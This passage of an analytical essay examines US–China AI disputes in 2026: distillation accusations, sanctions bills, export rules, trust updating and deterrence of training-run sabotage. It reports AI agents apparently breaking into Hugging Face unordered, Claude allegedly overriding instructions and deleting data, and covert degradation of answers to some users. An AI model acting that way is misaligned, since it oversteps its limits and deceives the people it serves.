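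The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. A foreign official who had read Anthropic's post and then heard the charge from an American diplomat might think it had two sources. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, concedes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted laboratories. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless, and an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai treats them as a pretext for new technology controls.

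That same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to punish distillers, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to determine which companies had carried out distillation attacks. The government would then have to publish a list and report to Congress, and could choose to impose sanctions. This is better than punishing companies on the word of their competitors, because someone other than the accuser has to make a finding. Just Security adds that the bill would make public some of the evidence that officials normally keep secret when they impose sanctions.

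Congress has still not defined the offence. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with industry to define a distillation attack. Businesses headquartered in China could not take part, so the accusers would help write the definition without the accused. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December.

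Officials made their most detailed accusation in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six developers. One of them, StepFun, was not among the seven Anthropic accused that month, so the agencies evidently had another source as well. But for DeepSeek, they listed only the models and skills it had allegedly copied, without sample prompts or account records.

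Even that list contains a mistake. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after that period ended. R1 came out in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the four Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the updates, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period. The mistake suggests that nobody compared the advisory with public release dates, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek. Outsiders could catch it only because the agencies had published some details.

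The agencies also inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The scale shows that the companies valued the answers, but it does not show how good their models would have been without them. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

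If distillation explains little of how China is catching up, sanctions against it will do less than intended to preserve an American lead. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. He wants Washington to punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation itself alone. An advantage of this approach is that American developers can prove the use of fraudulent accounts better than they can prove the rest of the charge.

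So far, the government has only threatened sanctions. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and that sanctions and the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist) would be "on the table". The watermark claim would be unusually easy to verify, since whoever holds the secret key could run the test in front of an independent expert, but Bessent does not seem to have published a result. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no Chinese model developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, and none seems to have been added for that reason since.

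The charges may still have had some deterrent effect in China. When American officials raised them with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no promises. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had since asked their industry ministry what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

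### Rules that merely followed one

On 19 November, the United States began to require licences for certain overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies advanced computing power above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot, which prefers to rent abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to a person quoted by The Business Times. The rule could easily be taken for a punishment, because it hurts an accused company and came two months after the agencies' accusation.

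The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issued the rule, gave another reason, which was to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Its announcement did not mention distillation (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise links the rule to concerns about chips being diverted to China and to the prospect of scrutiny by Congress.

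Those worries had grown after a different accusation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report from late October. According to the newspaper, American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. The public can't check that conclusion. If the report hastened the rule, an unverified accusation contributed to it, but not the one about distillation.

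The distillation charges may also have played some part in the rule. BIS said that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council had written it. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that Anthropic had also been citing distillation in its campaign for tighter export controls. Internal drafts would show how much weight officials gave the charges, but the announcement alone isn't enough evidence to call the rule a response to them.

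China's measures against Nvidia are just as hard to trace to one cause. Within two weeks of questioning the company about an alleged backdoor in the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities were urging firms to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that officials had also taken offence at a remark by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September the internet regulator told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which its public accusation had not covered. The backdoor accusation was therefore probably one of several reasons, along with China's wish to support its own chipmakers.

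Congress may soon make part of China's charge true of future chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One is Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, which deals with location checks. Cotton introduced it before China made the charge, so it was not a response. If it becomes law, Chinese officials who suspect a new Nvidia chip of reporting its location will be able to cite the act to support their suspicion.

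Two American inquiries into AI companies also appear to have had different origins. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had already admitted the break-in, so he was not relying on an unproved charge. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the break-in may not have prompted it, despite the timing.

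### How trust changes

There is little direct evidence of how the accusations have affected trust. No survey seems to have measured trust in a developer shortly before and after an accusation against it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites international surveys in which the share of people confident that AI companies would protect their data fell from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2024, but most of these disputes came later.

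There is equally little evidence that customers left. Schirano's tool sends Claude's work to competing models, but neither he nor Anthropic has published figures on how many customers switched, and a post can get 3 million views with very little effect on a company's sales.

Probability theory shows how trust should change. Suppose that in May a researcher thought there was a 2% chance that Anthropic was secretly weakening answers to people like her. After the company's admission in June, she might put the chance that it was doing so again at 20%. If she then sees weak evidence of a new case, with a likelihood ratio of 3, her estimate should rise from 20% to about 43%. The same evidence in May would have raised it from 2% to about 6%.

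She is right to react more strongly to the same evidence, because the company has shown it was willing to do this kind of thing. She should do so only for similar charges, though. The June limits make it more likely that a model would be secretly hampered at AI research, but they hardly affect the chance that Anthropic ordered Claude to delete a matchmaking service's data.

False alarms lower belief in later charges. Suppose an observer initially trusts an accuser as much as if she had seen it make eight true charges and two false ones, so she gives its next charge an 80% chance of being true. If the next five charges all turn out to be false, the tally becomes eight true out of 15, and her estimate falls to 53%. She is then much less likely to act on a later charge, even if it is correct and well supported.

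The tally changes only when somebody settles a charge, and most charges in these disputes remain unsettled. Audiences may also keep one tally for everyone who makes a similar complaint. Keeper's logs were fairly good evidence that Claude had overridden instructions, but they appeared among dozens of posts about "sabotage" that showed only bad code. A reader tired of those posts might have dismissed the logs too.

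American officials have since given customers another reason for suspicion. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that AI companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers would be less useful for training. This is covert degradation as defined in earlier sections. The agencies have a practical reason for keeping it covert, since a distiller that knows it has been caught can open a new account. But customers wrongly flagged as distillers would also get worse answers without being told.

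It isn't clear whether any provider has followed the advice. Even so, customers have had more reason since September to think an American provider could be secretly weakening its answers. Openly refusing suspected distillation requests would protect trust better, although it would reveal more to the distillers.

Accusations against a shared rival can also build trust. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect distillation, despite competing fiercely. Uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared, according to Just Security.

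### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

States could carry out sabotage as well as accuse one another of it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state with a decisive lead in AI might dominate all the others or lose control of what it had built. In their view, rivals would accept neither outcome and would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to such a lead.

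Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a ladder of possible steps. Rivals would first spy, then covertly tamper with training runs, then use malware to attack data centres or their power supplies, and at the extreme bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believed the major powers were already roughly in this position. To make the standoff more stable, they recommended that states make the ladder clear to each other and build data centres away from cities.

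Nuclear deterrence relies on attacks that nobody could mistake for an accident, but AI training runs often fail without any sabotage. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Those failures were visible, but if a saboteur altered the data to make a model slightly worse, the result would look like an ordinary disappointment. ByteDance's own engineers reportedly could not work out why their training had become unstable.

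Suppose one in 1,000 unexplained failures is sabotage, and investigators of one failure find traces that are 50 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident. The probability of sabotage is then about 5%, so a government that retaliated on that evidence would usually be punishing a rival for an accident.

A state that wants to use sabotage as a deterrent faces a dilemma. If it acts covertly, the victim may blame its own engineers, restart the training run and learn nothing about the attacker's resolve. If it acts openly, the victim understands the threat but also knows whom to retaliate against.

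### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

The victim would also like to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky modelled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), with cyberwarfare in mind. Their defender faces several possible attackers, of whom at most one gets the chance to attack. Only the attacker itself knows how much it would gain from attacking. The defender then sees a signal that may miss an attack, point to the wrong attacker or raise a false alarm. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses by retaliating against an innocent party, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who attacked.

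An attacker in this model attacks when

gain > harm from retaliation × (chance of retaliation if it attacks − chance if it doesn't)

A state that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to refrain from attacking, because deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the chance of retaliation against it. Suppose retaliation would do a state 10 units of harm, and the state faces a 60% chance of retaliation if it attacks and 10% if it doesn't. It attacks only if it would gain more than 5 units. If the defender is so suspicious that the state faces a 40% chance even when innocent, the threshold falls to 2 units.

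Suspicion of one attacker also encourages the others. Suppose a country detects 20 attacks, 10 by A and 10 by B, and its investigators blame the wrong attacker 30% of the time. The evidence then points to B in 10 cases, and B was responsible for seven of them. If the country retaliates whenever it is at least 60% sure, it retaliates against B in all 10. Now suppose A triples its attacks to 30. The evidence points to B in 16 cases, but nine of those attacks were A's, so the country is only 44% sure and stops retaliating against B. B can now attack more freely, although the evidence against it in any one case is the same as before.

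This process has a limit, because if B doubles its attacks, it is responsible for 14 of the 23 cases that point to it, or 61%, and the country starts retaliating again. Baliga and colleagues proved that their model has only one equilibrium even though attackers tend to encourage each other in this way.

They also showed that better detection can weaken deterrence. The table starts from the original example, in which B was responsible for seven of the 10 cases that point to it. The row on false alarms adds five accidents to those 10 cases and then removes them.

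| Change | Cases pointing to B that are really B's | Effect on deterring B |
|---|---|---|
| The country detects twice as many attacks, with the same error rate | 14 of 20 (70%) | Stronger, because it punishes more of B's attacks |
| It stops mistaking accidents for B's attacks | From 7 of 15 (47%) to 7 of 10 (70%) | Stronger, because it is sure enough to retaliate |
| It misses A's attacks instead of blaming B for them | 7 of 7 (100%) | Stronger, because even a cautious government would retaliate |
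| It detects five more attacks by A, but they look like B's | 7 of 15 (47%) | Weaker, because it no longer retaliates |
| New forensics sort the 10 cases into two groups | 4 of 4 (100%) and 3 of 6 (50%) | Weaker, because it punishes four of B's attacks instead of seven |

The forensics in the last row still help, because the country no longer retaliates against B for three attacks by A. A government may reasonably accept weaker deterrence in exchange for fewer mistakes.

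A defender can deter more attacks if it can commit in advance to retaliating, but it should not promise to retaliate after every alarm. If accidents often trigger a certain kind of alarm, retaliating after it punishes innocent suspects and gives them less reason to refrain from attacking.

Applied to AI, the model implies that poor attribution makes the MAIM threat both more believable and more dangerous. Sabotage is less risky when it is hard to trace, so rivals might well carry out their threats. They could also sabotage a state that isn't seeking dominance, and the victim could not easily distinguish the two kinds of attack. After a year of public American accusations against Chinese companies, many people would suspect China first if an important American training run failed. A third country, a criminal group or a resentful employee could exploit that suspicion. The model can't be used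 to calculate how likely this is, because Baliga and colleagues did not estimate its values from real attacks.

Critics of MAIM have focused on a related problem, that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to dominance. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or could mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance and provoke an unnecessary attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for clearer limits that apply earlier in development, so that states would not have to judge at the last moment whether a rival was close to dominance.

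Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing in essence that deterrence can work without certainty about what a rival is doing or exactly where it draws the line. This is a fair reply to doubts about monitoring a rival's progress, since nuclear powers lived with similar doubts. It is less convincing on attribution, because a state deciding whether to retaliate has to know whether anyone damaged its model and, if so, who.

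OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without anyone ordering them to attack, a possibility that none of these arguments covered in much depth. For four days after announcing the break-in, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, its investigators might have correctly traced the attack to an American company but wrongly concluded that Washington was carrying out a threat. Retaliation can't deter an attack that no government chose to make. An incident channel that both sides trusted would reduce such false alarms, which in the model strengthens deterrence.
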